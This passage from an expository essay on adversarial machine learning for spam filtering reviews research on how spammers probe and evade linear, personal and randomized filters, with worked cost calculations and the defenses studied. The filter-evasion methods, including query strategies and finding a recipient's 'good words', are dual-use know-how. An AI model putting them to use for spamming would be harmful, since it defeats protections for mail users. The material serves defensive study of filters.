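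| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 15.8% | 9,000 | 78,000 |

No disguise required more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, well within the guaranteed factor of two. The shorter lists required about a tenth as many test messages and only a few more changed words, so keeping most of the features secret would hardly have helped. Naive Bayes was harder to reverse engineer because it had fewer large weights.

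The table leaves out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer never found a first word that changed the verdict. The simulated spammer could only swap words in the body of the email, and sometimes other features determined the verdict. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. The filters also blocked 10% of the legitimate test mail, which the researchers attribute partly to inconsistent labelling by the volunteers. Filters that blocked less of it would have been easier to evade.

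Whether 261,000 test messages is a lot depends on how many adverts the spammer wants to send. Probing pays if

adverts delivered × profit per advert > test messages × cost per test

In the example, a disguised advert earns 1 unit. If a test message also costs 1 unit, a campaign that delivers a million adverts earns easily enough to cover 261,000 tests, but not the 6.5 million used in the worst run. Lowd and Meek designed their search to be simple to analyse, and say that a spammer with some knowledge of email could succeed with far fewer tests.

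### Evasion without learning the weights

The search used against filters with continuous features first estimates every weight. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, found that a spammer can skip this step. Their methods work if either the blocked or the passed messages form a convex set, meaning that anything on a straight line between two messages in the set is also in the set. Linear filters meet this condition, as do filters that pass everything within a certain distance of typical mail.

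Suppose the blocked messages form a convex set and there are D features. The spammer picks a budget and tests the 2D messages that spend all of it on a single feature, half by raising the feature and half by lowering it. If the filter blocks them all, convexity guarantees that it also blocks every way of dividing the budget among several features. If at least one passes, the budget is large enough. The spammer then tries a higher or lower budget, and needs L rounds in total:

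L = log₂ [log₂(C_high / C_low) / log₂(1 + ε)], rounded up

C_high and C_low are the initial upper and lower bounds on the minimum cost, and ε is the fraction above the minimum that the spammer will accept. If the bounds are 1 and 100 units and the spammer accepts 10% more than the minimum, L is 6. With 1,000 features, the search takes at most 12,000 queries. In the worst case, every method needs at least 1,000.

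A refined version needs on the order of L + D√L queries, whereas Lowd and Meek's method for linear filters needs on the order of D × L. The difference is much larger for filters with curved boundaries. Learning the whole boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many queries in the number of features, but finding a way across it with only small changes to the message does not.

If the set of messages that the filter passes is convex, the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. That counts as efficient in theory, but for 1,000 features D⁵ is 10^15, which is more queries than any spammer could send.

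The results also depend on how the costs of several changes combine. So far, the cost has been the sum of the individual changes. If the cost is the straight-line distance from the original advert, and the blocked messages form a convex set, every method needs at least this many queries in the worst case:

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

For a spammer who will accept twice the minimum cost, this number is about 1.3 million with 100 features and about 10^62 with 1,000. Unfortunately, the filter's owner can't choose the spammer's costs, and Nelson and colleagues consider the simple sum a natural measure for edits to an email.

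They also warn that real spammers may find these methods hard to use. The methods assume that the spammer knows the features and can test any combination of their values. But every test message has to be an actual email, and it is generally difficult to work out which email would produce the desired values.

### Does the case for secrecy hold?

Barreno argues that the less an attacker knows about a filter's training, the harder it is to find messages that the filter gets wrong. Barreno compares this with cryptography, where a good system stays secure even if everything except the key is public, and asks whether filters have anything that works like a key.

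Linear filters don't seem to resist probing as well as a good cryptosystem does. An attacker learns almost nothing about a cryptosystem's key from a wrong guess, but a spammer who gets a blocked message past a linear filter by adding one word learns something about that word. Lowd and Meek hoped that researchers would eventually find classifiers that are provably hard for any adversary to reverse engineer.

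Hiding a filter's features helps less when spammers can guess them. Spammers know that filters look at words, and the Hotmail experiment suggests that they need only a small share of those words. Barreno suggests choosing the features secretly or converting messages into a secret set of features, which might work for features that don't correspond to words.

Secrecy also depends on knowledge of one filter being of little use against another, and the evidence for this is mixed. Many people use the same words in their legitimate mail, so filters trained on it share some weaknesses, which Lowd and Meek could exploit without sending any test messages. But the words that work best against one filter may not work well against another. The best source of words for one of their filters was the worst for the other, even though both were trained on the same mail.

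A spammer who could not learn from the filter's verdicts also had to add four or five times as many words. In the running example, that would make evasion unprofitable. But the extra words make little difference if a spammer can paste in a page of ordinary text at almost no cost.

The case is weakest in its assumption that verdicts are hard to obtain. Anyone can open an account with a public email provider, and both research groups assume that the spammer does so. The provider can't hide the verdicts from its own users, since they need to receive their mail. It can stop sending bounce messages and block images hosted on the sender's server, since loading them tells the sender that someone has opened the message. Barreno recommends such measures but concedes that nobody can remove every source of feedback.

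Keeping a filter secret probably works better for a company that filters only its employees' mail, because outsiders can't open accounts there. It may also work better if every user has a different filter, because a test account then mainly reveals how that account's filter behaves.

### Making test messages less useful

The simplest precaution is to show users only the verdict, not the score. With scores, the spammer in the example needs just seven test messages to learn all the weights, one with the bare advert and one with each good word added. With verdicts alone, the spammer has to search longer. Even so, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, used only accept-or-reject answers to get modified versions of all 500 of their test files past each of two detectors of malicious PDF files.

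Delaying verdicts slows a search in which each test depends on the result of the last, but does much less against a spammer who can send many tests at once. In the convex example, all the tests in a round can be sent together, so even if every verdict took a day, the search would take only six days. Lowd and Meek also suggest running queries in parallel. Delays inconvenience ordinary users too, because delaying a verdict also delays the mail.

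A delay may be more useful if the owner retrains the filter in the meantime, since the earlier answers may be out of date by the time they arrive. Fast retraining also gives a spammer who finds a successful disguise less time to earn back the cost of the tests. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to beat today's filter would help tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues left open whether their search works against a filter that learns from the test messages.

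The provider could also limit how much mail an account accepts from unfamiliar senders. At 100 messages a day, 10,000 tests take 100 days with one account but one day with 100 accounts. How well the limit works therefore depends on how well the provider can stop people from opening accounts in bulk.

A defender can also look for the test messages, since a spammer searching for a disguise sends many that differ by only a word or two. Dang and colleagues point out that the files in their own search resembled one another. Nelson and colleagues note that starting the search from the advert itself makes the attacker's intentions easier to guess. Nelson's group ignored this problem because they were looking for the best possible attack, but a real spammer might have to use extra queries to hide the search.

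However, a filter that blocked every series of nearly identical messages would cause false positives, because newsletters also fit that pattern and companies try out different versions of them before a mailing.

If the owner finds a test account and closes it, the spammer would know that the tests had been noticed. Barreno suggests misleading the spammer instead. For example, the filter might deliver everything sent to the suspicious account, so that the spammer concludes that the bare advert passes and sends it to everyone else, whose filters block it. A careful spammer would check the result with a second account that the owner doesn't suspect. And if the first account belongs to an ordinary user, that person now gets all the spam.

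## A different filter for each user

A spammer learns less from a test account if every user's filter is different. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, recommended training a separate filter on each user's own mail. His example of a word that indicates legitimate mail was "Lisp", a programming language, which appeared in much of his legitimate mail and none of his spam. He called it "a kind of password" for writing to him. *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) reports that the essay sparked public interest in personal filters, and that within two years most widely used anti-spam products included one.

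Graham expected a personal filter to be more accurate, to let users decide what counts as spam, and to be harder to evade. His evidence was about accuracy. His filter, trained on about 4,000 spams and 4,000 other messages, missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 of his own spams and blocked no legitimate mail. He supported the claim about evasion only with an argument, made most strongly in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002). He argued that the words that best identify legitimate mail are the names of friends and family and the terms people use at work. These differ between recipients, so spammers have no way of finding out what they are.

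### What it does to the spammer's profit

Suppose half the users' filters respond only to the three strongest good words in the running example, with weights of −3, −2 and −2. The other half respond only to the other three good words, with the same weights. Adding either set of three lowers the advert's score from +6 to −1, but only in half the filters.

| What the spammer sends | Share delivered | Gain per recipient |
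|---|---|---|
| The same three words to everyone | half | 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 |
| All six words to everyone | all | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| The right three words to each recipient | all | 4 − 3 = 1 |

A spammer who can't tell the two groups apart does best by leaving the advert undisguised. Sending everyone the same three good words would help the spammer only if they worked on more than three-quarters of the filters, so the defense depends on how much people's good words overlap.

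It also depends on the spammer paying for the words in blocked messages. If the spammer pays only for words in delivered messages, sending one trio to everyone earns 0.5 units per recipient. The spammer can also send both versions to everyone. Each recipient then sees exactly one of them, so the spammer earns the full unit per recipient without knowing anything about the recipients. Two groups are therefore not enough if sending is cheap. The filters have to differ in so many ways that covering them all takes an impractical number of versions.

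A personal filter can also be very easy to evade for somebody who knows the right words. Graham's filter looked at the fifteen words in a message whose spam probabilities were furthest from 50%, and combined them like this:

probability of spam = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

The words most typical of legitimate mail had a spam probability of 0.01, and those most typical of spam had 0.99. If eight of the fifteen words are at 0.01 and seven at 0.99, the message's combined spam probability is 1%, and it passes easily. One spam got through to Graham because it happened to mention Perl, Python, Tcl, scripting and Morris, the name of a good friend. He pointed out that it probably wouldn't have got past the filter of someone with other interests and friends. But a spammer who knew his interests could have written it on purpose.

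### Finding one person's good words

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, tested how hard these words are to find and presented the results at a conference in 2004. According to his later article in Virus Bulletin, he first added random words to a short spam message without using feedback, and only 0.04% of the messages got through.

He then gave the attacker feedback by putting a "web bug" in each message, a remote image that notifies the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Whenever a message got through, he used its random words to train a second Bayesian filter for the attacker. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam delivered.

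The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a programming mailing list, Peters (2004) guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott there. The words had no effect on Peters's own filter, so the attacker would have had to search again for words that worked on it.

Repeating the tests for every recipient is expensive. Graham quotes a spammer who charged $22,000 to mail a list of 250 million addresses, or less than a hundredth of a cent each. At that price, 10,000 test messages to one person cost about 88 cents, and testing the whole list would take 2.5 trillion messages. When many people share a filter, one series of tests serves for all of them. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought the attack was impractical against one user but might be useful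 against a large group with a single filter configuration.

The attack also fails if the recipient's mail program doesn't load remote images. Atwood writes in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that, with Windows XP Service Pack 2, Outlook Express blocked them by default in mail from anyone outside the user's address book.

But a spammer can find good words without any feedback. Another participant in the mailing-list discussion suggested collecting them from web pages and public posts that mention the target's address. Graham-Cumming replied in *spam classification breaker* (2004) that he had already tried this. About 40% of the uncommon words that appeared near his address were purely good words for his filter. The method was less effective than the web bugs, but he thought it was practical.

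At that rate, a spammer has to add seven or eight words on average to include three good ones. In the running example, adding that many words costs more than a delivery is worth unless padding is nearly free. Graham-Cumming was also an unusually easy target because he had published so much. Still, Graham was wrong to say that spammers could not find such words.

Peters had seen an even simpler trick, though very rarely. The spammer replies to something the target posted on a public mailing list and keeps the subject line and full text, which almost certainly contain good words for that person's filter. Peters thought it was a poor sales technique, because people open replies to their own posts but an advert there is more likely to annoy them than to make them buy something.

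### The words everybody uses

A spammer may not need personal words if most people's mail shares enough good words. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, an early reply to Graham, argued that personalization was much less powerful than people believed. Spammers would train filters on the many public examples of ordinary mail, then write adverts that got past them. The essay predicted that Bayesian filters would stop working within a year of wide deployment, but the learned filter that Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested years later still worked well.

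But people's vocabularies do overlap. Stern and colleagues found 982 of the 1,000 most common English words in Ling-Spam, where they made up 43% of the text. Wittel and Wu added words from a similar list to a very short spam. When they added 100 words, SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate and the other 57 as unsure. CRM114, another learned filter, caught every version, even with 400 added words.

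This is weak evidence against personal filters. Wittel and Wu had trained both programs on public collections, so neither had learned one person's vocabulary. Virus Bulletin also reports criticism that their test messages contained hardly any header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. A personal filter might have recognized the spam by its headers, or given the common words much less weight.

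Stern and colleagues instead used common words to make personal filters block legitimate mail. They added about 100 of these words to each spam message in Ling-Spam, in both the training and test mail. The precision of the better filter they tested fell from 94% to 84%, which implies that false positives rose from about 28 to about 88 out of 2,412 legitimate messages. The attack needs no information about individual users, because nearly all of them use these words. However, the biggest spammers would have to cooperate, and any who left the words out would get more of their own mail delivered.

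They preferred to have the filter ignore guessable words, the proposal that Virus Bulletin later described. This makes the filter as personal as possible, but it discards a lot of evidence that helps with ordinary mail.

### One table for 400,000 filters

Big email providers had a more basic problem with personal filters, which was storing them. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) worked with mail from 400,000 users that contained 40 million distinct words. Giving each user a separate weight for every word would have required 16 trillion weights. Most users had also labelled far too few messages to train their own filter.

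Their solution was to give every user the same global filter plus a set of personal corrections, and to store all of it in one table of fixed size. When a message arrives for a user called Barney, the system enters each word twice, once as it stands ("viagra") and once with Barney's name attached ("barney_viagra"). A hash function, which turns any piece of text into an apparently random number, assigns each entry to a slot in the table. The score is then

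score = Σ [s(word) × W(slot of word) + s(user_word) × W(slot of user_word)]

where W is the weight stored in a slot, and s is +1 or −1, chosen by a second hash function. If most people report mail about Viagra and Barney wants to receive it, "viagra" acquires a positive contribution and "barney_viagra" a negative one. Everyone else's filter stays the same. A new misspelling automatically has a slot too, because the system doesn't keep a dictionary.

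With so many possible entries, unrelated ones inevitably share slots, although most of the 16 trillion combinations never occur in anybody's mail. The random signs make the resulting errors cancel out on average. The system also learns the weights after assigning entries to slots, so it tends not to put a large weight on a slot whose entries would need conflicting weights.

Attenberg and colleagues trained the system on ten days of mail and tested it on the next four. They had 3.2 million messages in total and fixed the false positive rate at 1%. For comparison they used a global filter with 67 million slots, more than one per word. The combined filter needed only about 4 million slots to leave 30% less spam in people's inboxes. (They didn't publish the absolute error rates.)

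Users who had labelled few messages or none also benefited if the table was large enough. According to the researchers, the personal weights absorb the most active users' unusual preferences, for instance about newsletters, so the global weights represent what people agree on. In a small table, the active users gained at the expense of the others because their personal weights interfered with the global ones.

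Sculley and Cormack's *Going Mini* made the personal part much smaller. Its "mini-filters" used between 2 and 64 features per user, each a four-character string, while typical filters used about a million. They also took the global filter's score as an input. The combination performed as well as or better than the best filters with the full set of features, and was small enough to keep in fast memory for a very large number of users.

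### Better fit or harder evasion?

The 30% reduction measures how well the filters fit the mail as it arrived, since Attenberg and colleagues didn't alter any spam to get past them. Some of the gain may still have come from making evasion harder. Spammers in 2009 had presumably adapted their messages to the provider's existing filter, and the personal weights could have caught adverts that fooled the global ones. But disagreement between users about whether newsletters are spam would produce the same improvement, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

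They did simulate one kind of hostile behavior on a public collection of 75,419 emails, by replacing the labels from 20% or 40% of the recipients with random ones. With enough slots, the combined filter clearly beat the global one. This helps protect against people who sabotage the training data, but the experiment didn't measure how many good words a spammer would need to get past the filter.

To find out, somebody would have to add the words that work best against the global filter to blocked spam, then count how many users' combined filters let it through. The result would probably depend on how much those users had labelled. For someone who has never labelled a message, the personal part contains only interference from other entries, so in practice that person has the global filter, with the weaknesses that Lowd and Meek exploited without any feedback. In the running example, a trio that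 works against the global weights is still profitable if more than three-quarters of users have done nothing to change them.

Users who never label their mail may also be the ones spammers care about most. Graham put the response rate for spam as low as 15 per million, and suspected that these 15 people wouldn't bother to train a filter. He therefore urged AOL and Microsoft to start everyone with a filter based on mail that all their users had sorted. This gives passive users some protection, but it lets spammers design their mail to evade a single filter.

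Suppose half the users label their mail and never buy anything, while the other half label nothing and make all the purchases. If a delivery is still worth 4 units on average, a delivery to a passive user is worth 8. A trio that reaches only the passive users earns 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1, the same as the spammer earned before anyone had a personal filter. Personal filters therefore give the active users cleaner inboxes without giving the spammer a reason to stop.

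### Messages written for one recipient

In the example, knowing which three words a recipient's filter treats as signs of legitimate mail is worth 1 unit, so tailoring is worthwhile if the research and writing cost less than that. Personal filters are unlikely to stop a sender for whom a delivery is worth 20 units, as it might be for a fraudster, because sending all six words to everyone already earns 14 units, and tailoring raises this to 17.

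Writing the message used to be a serious obstacle for ordinary advertisers. Graham argued in *So Far, So Good* that filters had shifted "the burden of cleverness" from the few capable people who write spam software to the many less capable ones who write the adverts. Language models largely undo that shift, because the software can now write the adverts too. A model that has read someone's web page can write a short message about that person's work, in which the good words fit the subject. This also partly answers Peters's objection to the reply trick, since the pitch no longer has to look like an advert stuck onto an old post.

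Tailoring weakens retraining too, since each recipient's message has different wording.

A spammer who has only public text doesn't know the words a recipient uses only in private, so those words would still work as passwords. Improving a message's wording also doesn't change the server that sends it or the site it links to. Graham expected filters to eventually rely mainly on links and headers, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack's success with headers alone supports his prediction.

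## Randomized filters

A spammer who finds words that get past a personal filter can keep using them until someone retrains the filter. A randomized filter chooses all or part of its decision rule at random, so words that get one message through may fail on the next.

A randomized filter can choose its threshold at random, so that a borderline message sometimes passes and sometimes doesn't. It can also use a random subset of features, add random noise to its weights, or pick at random from several trained classifiers. In each case the owner decides how often to make a new random choice, for instance once per message or once per day.

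Randomness can easily do more harm than good. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) mentions a filter that tries to confuse attackers by giving the correct verdict with a probability of only 0.8. Even if it made no other mistakes, this filter would block a fifth of legitimate mail and deliver a fifth of undisguised spam. It also wouldn't confuse a patient spammer for long. If the filter makes a new random draw for each message, a spammer who sends the same test message five times and accepts the majority verdict will be right 94% of the time.

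### Two filters or their average

Suppose the owner in the running example trains two filters that rely on different words. Filter A gives the six good words weights of −4, −3, −3, 0, 0 and 0. Filter B gives them 0, 0, 0, −4, −3 and −3. The advert scores +6 in both, and the system picks A or B with equal probability for each message. Adding any two of the three words with negative weights in A gets the advert past A but doesn't change its score in B.

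The owner could also average the two filters into a single fixed one, with weights of −2, −1.5, −1.5, −2, −1.5 and −1.5.

| Words the spammer adds | Gain against a random choice of A or B | Gain against the fixed average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Two that beat the same filter | 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0 | −2 |
| Two that beat one filter and one other | 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 | −3 |
| Two that beat A and two that beat B | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

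The spammer can't make a profit against either the random choice or the fixed average, whereas two words would earn 2 units against A alone. The owner therefore doesn't need randomness to get this improvement. The fixed average also does just as well when a delivery is worth more. If the value is V and V is at least 4, two words earn V/2 − 2 against the random choice and four words earn V − 4, which is at least as much. Four words also earn V − 4 against the average.

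The average is the better defense if added words reduce the spammer's payoff only when the message arrives. A spammer who adds two words then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 against the random choice and 0 against the average.

So a study should test whether a randomized filter is harder to evade than a fixed filter that uses the same information, not just harder than one of the filters it draws from.

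### Where randomness does help

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, proved that in their model a randomized filter affects either side's payoff only through its probability of blocking each possible message. Randomizing lets the filter's owner set these probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a fixed filter allows only 0 or 1. Intermediate values are useful if the owner wants to make a disguise unprofitable without blocking every legitimate message that resembles it.

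In their model, a sender is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user. The attacker picks a version v of the attack, earns a reward R(v), and loses a fixed amount c_d if the defender detects it:

attacker's payoff = R(v) − c_d × (1 if detected, 0 if not)

defender's payoff = −(attacker's payoff) − [(1 − p)/p] × c_fa × P(false alarm)

Here c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. A fixed rule usually can't be part of an equilibrium. If the defender commits to one, the attacker picks the most rewarding version that it passes, and the defender then wants to block that version. At equilibrium, the defender instead draws a threshold at random and blocks anything that would be worth at least that much to an attacker. If the possible rewards in increasing order are r₁, r₂ and so on, the probability of placing the threshold at rᵢ is

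(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d

for every threshold the defender uses except possibly the lowest and the highest. Each increase in reward then brings just enough extra risk of detection to cancel it out, so the attacker gains nothing by being greedier. The attacker, for their part, uses most of the rewarding versions in proportion to how often ordinary users produce them. That leaves the defender with no reason to prefer one threshold over another.

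The result also makes the equilibrium much easier to find. With n possible messages there are 2ⁿ fixed rules, but the defender needs to consider at most n + 1 thresholds.

Dritsoula and colleagues say their model doesn't cover email spam, because their attacker keeps the reward even when detected, whereas a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. They have in mind cases like fake news and malicious apps, which do some of their damage before anyone removes them. However, the spammer's payoff in the running example does fit the model if added words reduce it by the same amount whether or not the message arrives, because being blocked then always lowers the payoff by 4 units, the value of a delivery.

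The formula gives a sensible answer for that spammer. With its original six weights, the filter needs to stop the advert with three good words, which scores −1. Leaving out the fourth word saves the spammer 1 unit and being blocked costs 4, so the filter should block the three-word version with a probability of 1/4. The owner can do this by using a cut-off of −2 for a random quarter of messages and 0 for the rest:

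three words: 0.75 × 4 − 3 = 0

four words: 4 − 4 = 0

The spammer makes no profit against the random cut-off, as with a fixed cut-off of −2. But the random cut-off blocks only a quarter of the legitimate messages that score between −2 and 0, while the fixed one blocks all of them. The spammer never does better against the random cut-off than against the fixed one, whatever a delivery is worth.

Here a random cut-off has an advantage over any fixed cut-off that makes evasion equally unprofitable, but only if the spammer also pays for words in blocked messages. If only delivered words cost anything, adding three words earns an average of 0.75 × (4 − 3) = 0.75 against the random cut-off and nothing against the fixed one.

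A random threshold doesn't remove the trade-off between catching attacks and not flagging legitimate users either. When Dritsoula and colleagues raised the penalty for a false alarm, the defender chose higher thresholds and the attacker's payoff increased.

### How often to use each classifier

An owner with two trained classifiers has to decide how often to use each. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) studied this decision when a spammer collects many of the filter's verdicts and uses them to train a copy of the filter.

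They first showed that a fixed filter is easy to copy. If the owner can efficiently learn the filter from labelled mail, the spammer can efficiently learn it from the filter's verdicts. A random choice between two classifiers is harder to copy, because no single classifier matches both. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of messages and the filter uses the less accurate one with probability p, then even the best single copy gets this share of verdicts wrong:

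copy's error = Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

Two accurate classifiers can't disagree often. If one is wrong on 2% of messages and the other on 3%, they disagree on at most 5%, so the copy is wrong on at most 2.5%. Vorobeychik and Li saw this effect with Enron mail when they divided the features between two classifiers and chose between them at random. The random choice made copying less accurate, but the advantage shrank as the owner trained on more mail and the classifiers became more alike.

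They then looked for the best value of p. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the classifiers' error rates, with ε₁ the larger, and let β be the importance of confusing the spammer relative to classifying ordinary mail correctly. The owner should use each classifier half the time if

βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

and should always use the more accurate one if the inequality goes the other way. One might expect a compromise, such as using the better classifier 80% of the time. But each step towards an even split adds the same amount to the copy's error and the same amount to the owner's own error. If the first step is worth taking, so are all the others.

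A wrong copy only matters if it makes attacks fail, so Vorobeychik and Li also modeled the attacks themselves. In a targeted attack, the spammer writes a message that is certain to pass one of the classifiers, and it passes the other with probability 1 − Δ. An even split is then the owner's best choice, regardless of how accurate the classifiers are, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. If Δ is 5%, that is still 97.5%. The formula also implies that more accurate classifiers offer less protection, because they are more alike. (Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using bad classifiers, and treat this as a limitation of looking only at targeted attacks.)

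The 97.5% figure is probably too pessimistic, because it is based on the assumption that the classifiers disagree about disguised spam no more often than about ordinary mail. The spammer chose the two-word disguise to beat only one of filters A and B, so the filters could disagree about every advert with such a disguise, and let each one through half the time, even if they agree about almost all ordinary mail.

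But a spammer who knows both classifiers can look for a message that gets past both. If there is one, the attack always works, whatever the value of p. In the running example, such a message takes four words.

Vorobeychik and Li reach a very different conclusion for indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of messages that the attacker hasn't picked individually. Against these, the owner should usually just use the more accurate classifier. Using both can be better when the more accurate one is also much easier to attack, because this may steer the attacker towards the other. They think spam tends to be indiscriminate, while spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for particular people) is more targeted.

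That seems to rule out randomization for ordinary spam, but the conclusion depends heavily on how they model an indiscriminate attack. In the versions they analyse, any message that the attack affects fools both classifiers equally, so randomizing can't make the attack fail and only sends some of the mail to a worse classifier. A bulk spammer who has learned A's good words doesn't fit this description, even when sending the same advert to a million people, because the words work against A but fail against B, as in the targeted model.

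### What the experiments compared

In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed adding noise to a filter's decision boundary. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues summarize the argument that a spammer who doesn't know the exact boundary expects to gain less from each message and has to make more changes to get the same share of spam delivered.

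The running example supports this, but it also shows that noise can weaken the filter against poorly disguised spam. Suppose the filter randomly adds 2 points to each score or subtracts 2. The advert with three good words scores −1, so it now gets through only half the time, and the spammer needs a fourth word to be sure of delivery. But the two-word version, which scores +1 and was always blocked before, now also gets through half the time.

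Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, tested a filter that chose at random between two classifiers. They compressed the word counts of each message in a set of 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails into 20 numbers. One classifier, used for comparison, was trained on all 20. The randomized filter's two classifiers were each trained on a random set of 10, and the sets could overlap. The simulated spammer shifted the messages' numbers in whatever direction caused the most errors, with a penalty for large shifts, and planned a separate attack against each system.

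| | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier with 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two alternating classifiers with 10 each | 96.2% | 86.8% |

The randomized filter was far more accurate under attack, but its error rate on untouched mail was more than twice as high. On these figures, it is more accurate on average if the mail is under attack more than about 10% of the time. Average accuracy may not be the right measure for a mail filter, since Colbaugh and colleagues don't separate false positives from missed spam.

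The experiment also didn't include a fixed combination of the two small classifiers. As with A and B, averaging them might have protected the filter just as well and reduced accuracy less on untouched mail. The experiment is good evidence against relying on the single classifier it tested, but it can't show how much of the 20-point improvement came from randomness.

Rota Bulò and colleagues extended the Nash game by Brückner and colleagues to filters with random weights. The filter's owner chooses the mean and variance of each weight, and the spammer chooses a probability distribution over altered messages. Training consists of searching for an equilibrium between these two choices.

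They compared the resulting filter with an ordinary SVM, the Nash SVM and the SVM trained against worst-case changes to features. Each was trained on 1,000 messages from the TREC 2007 collection, represented by which of 1,000 words they contained. Each blocked 1% of legitimate mail. The four did about equally well until a simulated spammer started adding and removing words. Then only the filter from the randomized game and the SVM trained against worst-case changes gave more protection than the ordinary SVM.

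Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute this to weights spread more evenly over the words, which forced the spammer to change more words. Unpredictability can't have contributed much, because the spammer in the test had perfect knowledge of the filter and changed the words with the largest weights first. The worst-case training also worked, and it involves no randomness. The researchers leave open how the improvement relates to their use of probability distributions. One possible explanation is that planning for a range of attacks produces a better filter even if the owner then uses it with fixed weights.

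In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) use decision trees, which classify a message through a series of questions, such as how often "$" occurs. They train a large pool of trees and draw a few at random for each message. They report that this made tree-based filters more robust on spam and intrusion data.

They illustrate the idea with three trees. A spammer can beat one tree by changing a single feature, and a majority by changing two. If the system draws a particular pair and passes the message only when both trees judge it legitimate, the spammer has to change three features. A fixed filter that always used the same pair and rule would also require three changes, so the extra protection in this example comes from requiring agreement, which can also increase false positives.

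Yang and Chen make the stronger point that drawing trees at random doesn't help much if nearly all of them have the same weakness. They trained an ordinary forest of 100 trees on a spam collection with 57 features and found that nine of the features appeared in at least 80 of the trees. Their training method therefore makes a feature less likely to appear in a tree if changing it would often change the verdict from spam to legitimate.

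### Testing, resending and lost accuracy

Randomized filters have an advantage over filters that rely on secret weights, because the owner can reveal everything except the next draw. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that both sides know all the costs and how ordinary users behave, so the attacker can work out the defender's probabilities. They show that the defender's equilibrium strategy still guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the attacker does. Barreno wanted a counterpart to the cryptographic key, and the draw works somewhat like one.

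A spammer can still learn the probabilities from test messages. If the system draws A or B for each message, the spammer can try all 15 pairs of good words seven times each. A pair that beats one of the filters has less than a 1% chance of failing seven times in a row, so about 100 tests are enough to sort the words into two groups. This would defeat a filter that relies on keeping the groups secret, but not the system in the table above, because the spammer can't profit there even with full knowledge of both filters.

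Drawing the filter once a day is much riskier. Each morning, the spammer can send a test message with two of A's words. If it arrives, the day's filter is A; otherwise it is B. After that, two words per message are enough, and each advert earns 4 − 2 = 2 units. The same attack works for any period long enough to test the filter and send the campaign.

Drawing for each message has the opposite problem, because it gives the spammer a new chance with every copy. If sending is nearly free and the spammer loses nothing by adding words to a message that gets blocked, the spammer can send each recipient three copies with two good words. At least one copy arrives 87.5% of the time, whereas a fixed filter would have blocked all three or none.

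The filter's owner could reduce both problems by making the random draw depend on the recipient, the text and a secret number that keeps it unpredictable. Identical copies sent to the same person would then get the same verdict, and a spammer would learn little from a test account about how the filter treats anyone else's mail. The spammer would have to reword each copy to get a new draw, which is easy to automate, so this helps most when the owner can also limit how much mail a stranger sends to one address.

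A filter that chooses among classifiers at random has the average of their error rates, so it does worse on ordinary mail than the best of them unless they are equally good. To avoid losing much accuracy, the owner needs several accurate classifiers with different weaknesses. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach* notes that the early experiments used only two classifiers, with no discussion of how to get more.

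Colbaugh and colleagues found that naive Bayes was about 97% accurate on their training mail with anywhere from 5 to 100,000 compressed features, which suggests that a filter's owner could build many small classifiers. But 97% is well below the accuracy a mail filter needs.

Random false positives are also harder to notice and fix. Suppose a newsletter scores −1 and goes to 1,000 subscribers whose mail passes through the filter with the random cut-off. About 250 of them won't get it, and a different 250 or so will miss the next week's issue. If the publisher sends a test copy to find out what's wrong, there is a three in four chance that it arrives.

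## Spreading weight evenly over features

Rota Bulò and colleagues credited evenly spread weights for their randomized filter's resistance. A filter's owner can aim for such weights without randomization.

If a filter relies on a few strong words, a spammer who knows them can easily evade it by adding only those words. In the running example, the weights of the six good words add up to −10, and the three strongest account for −7. If the owner divides the same −10 equally, each word has a weight of about −1.67.

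| Words added, strongest first | Score, original weights | Score, even weights | Spammer's gain, original | Spammer's gain, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +2.67 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The spammer now needs four words. They cost 4 units and a delivery is worth 4, so evasion no longer pays.

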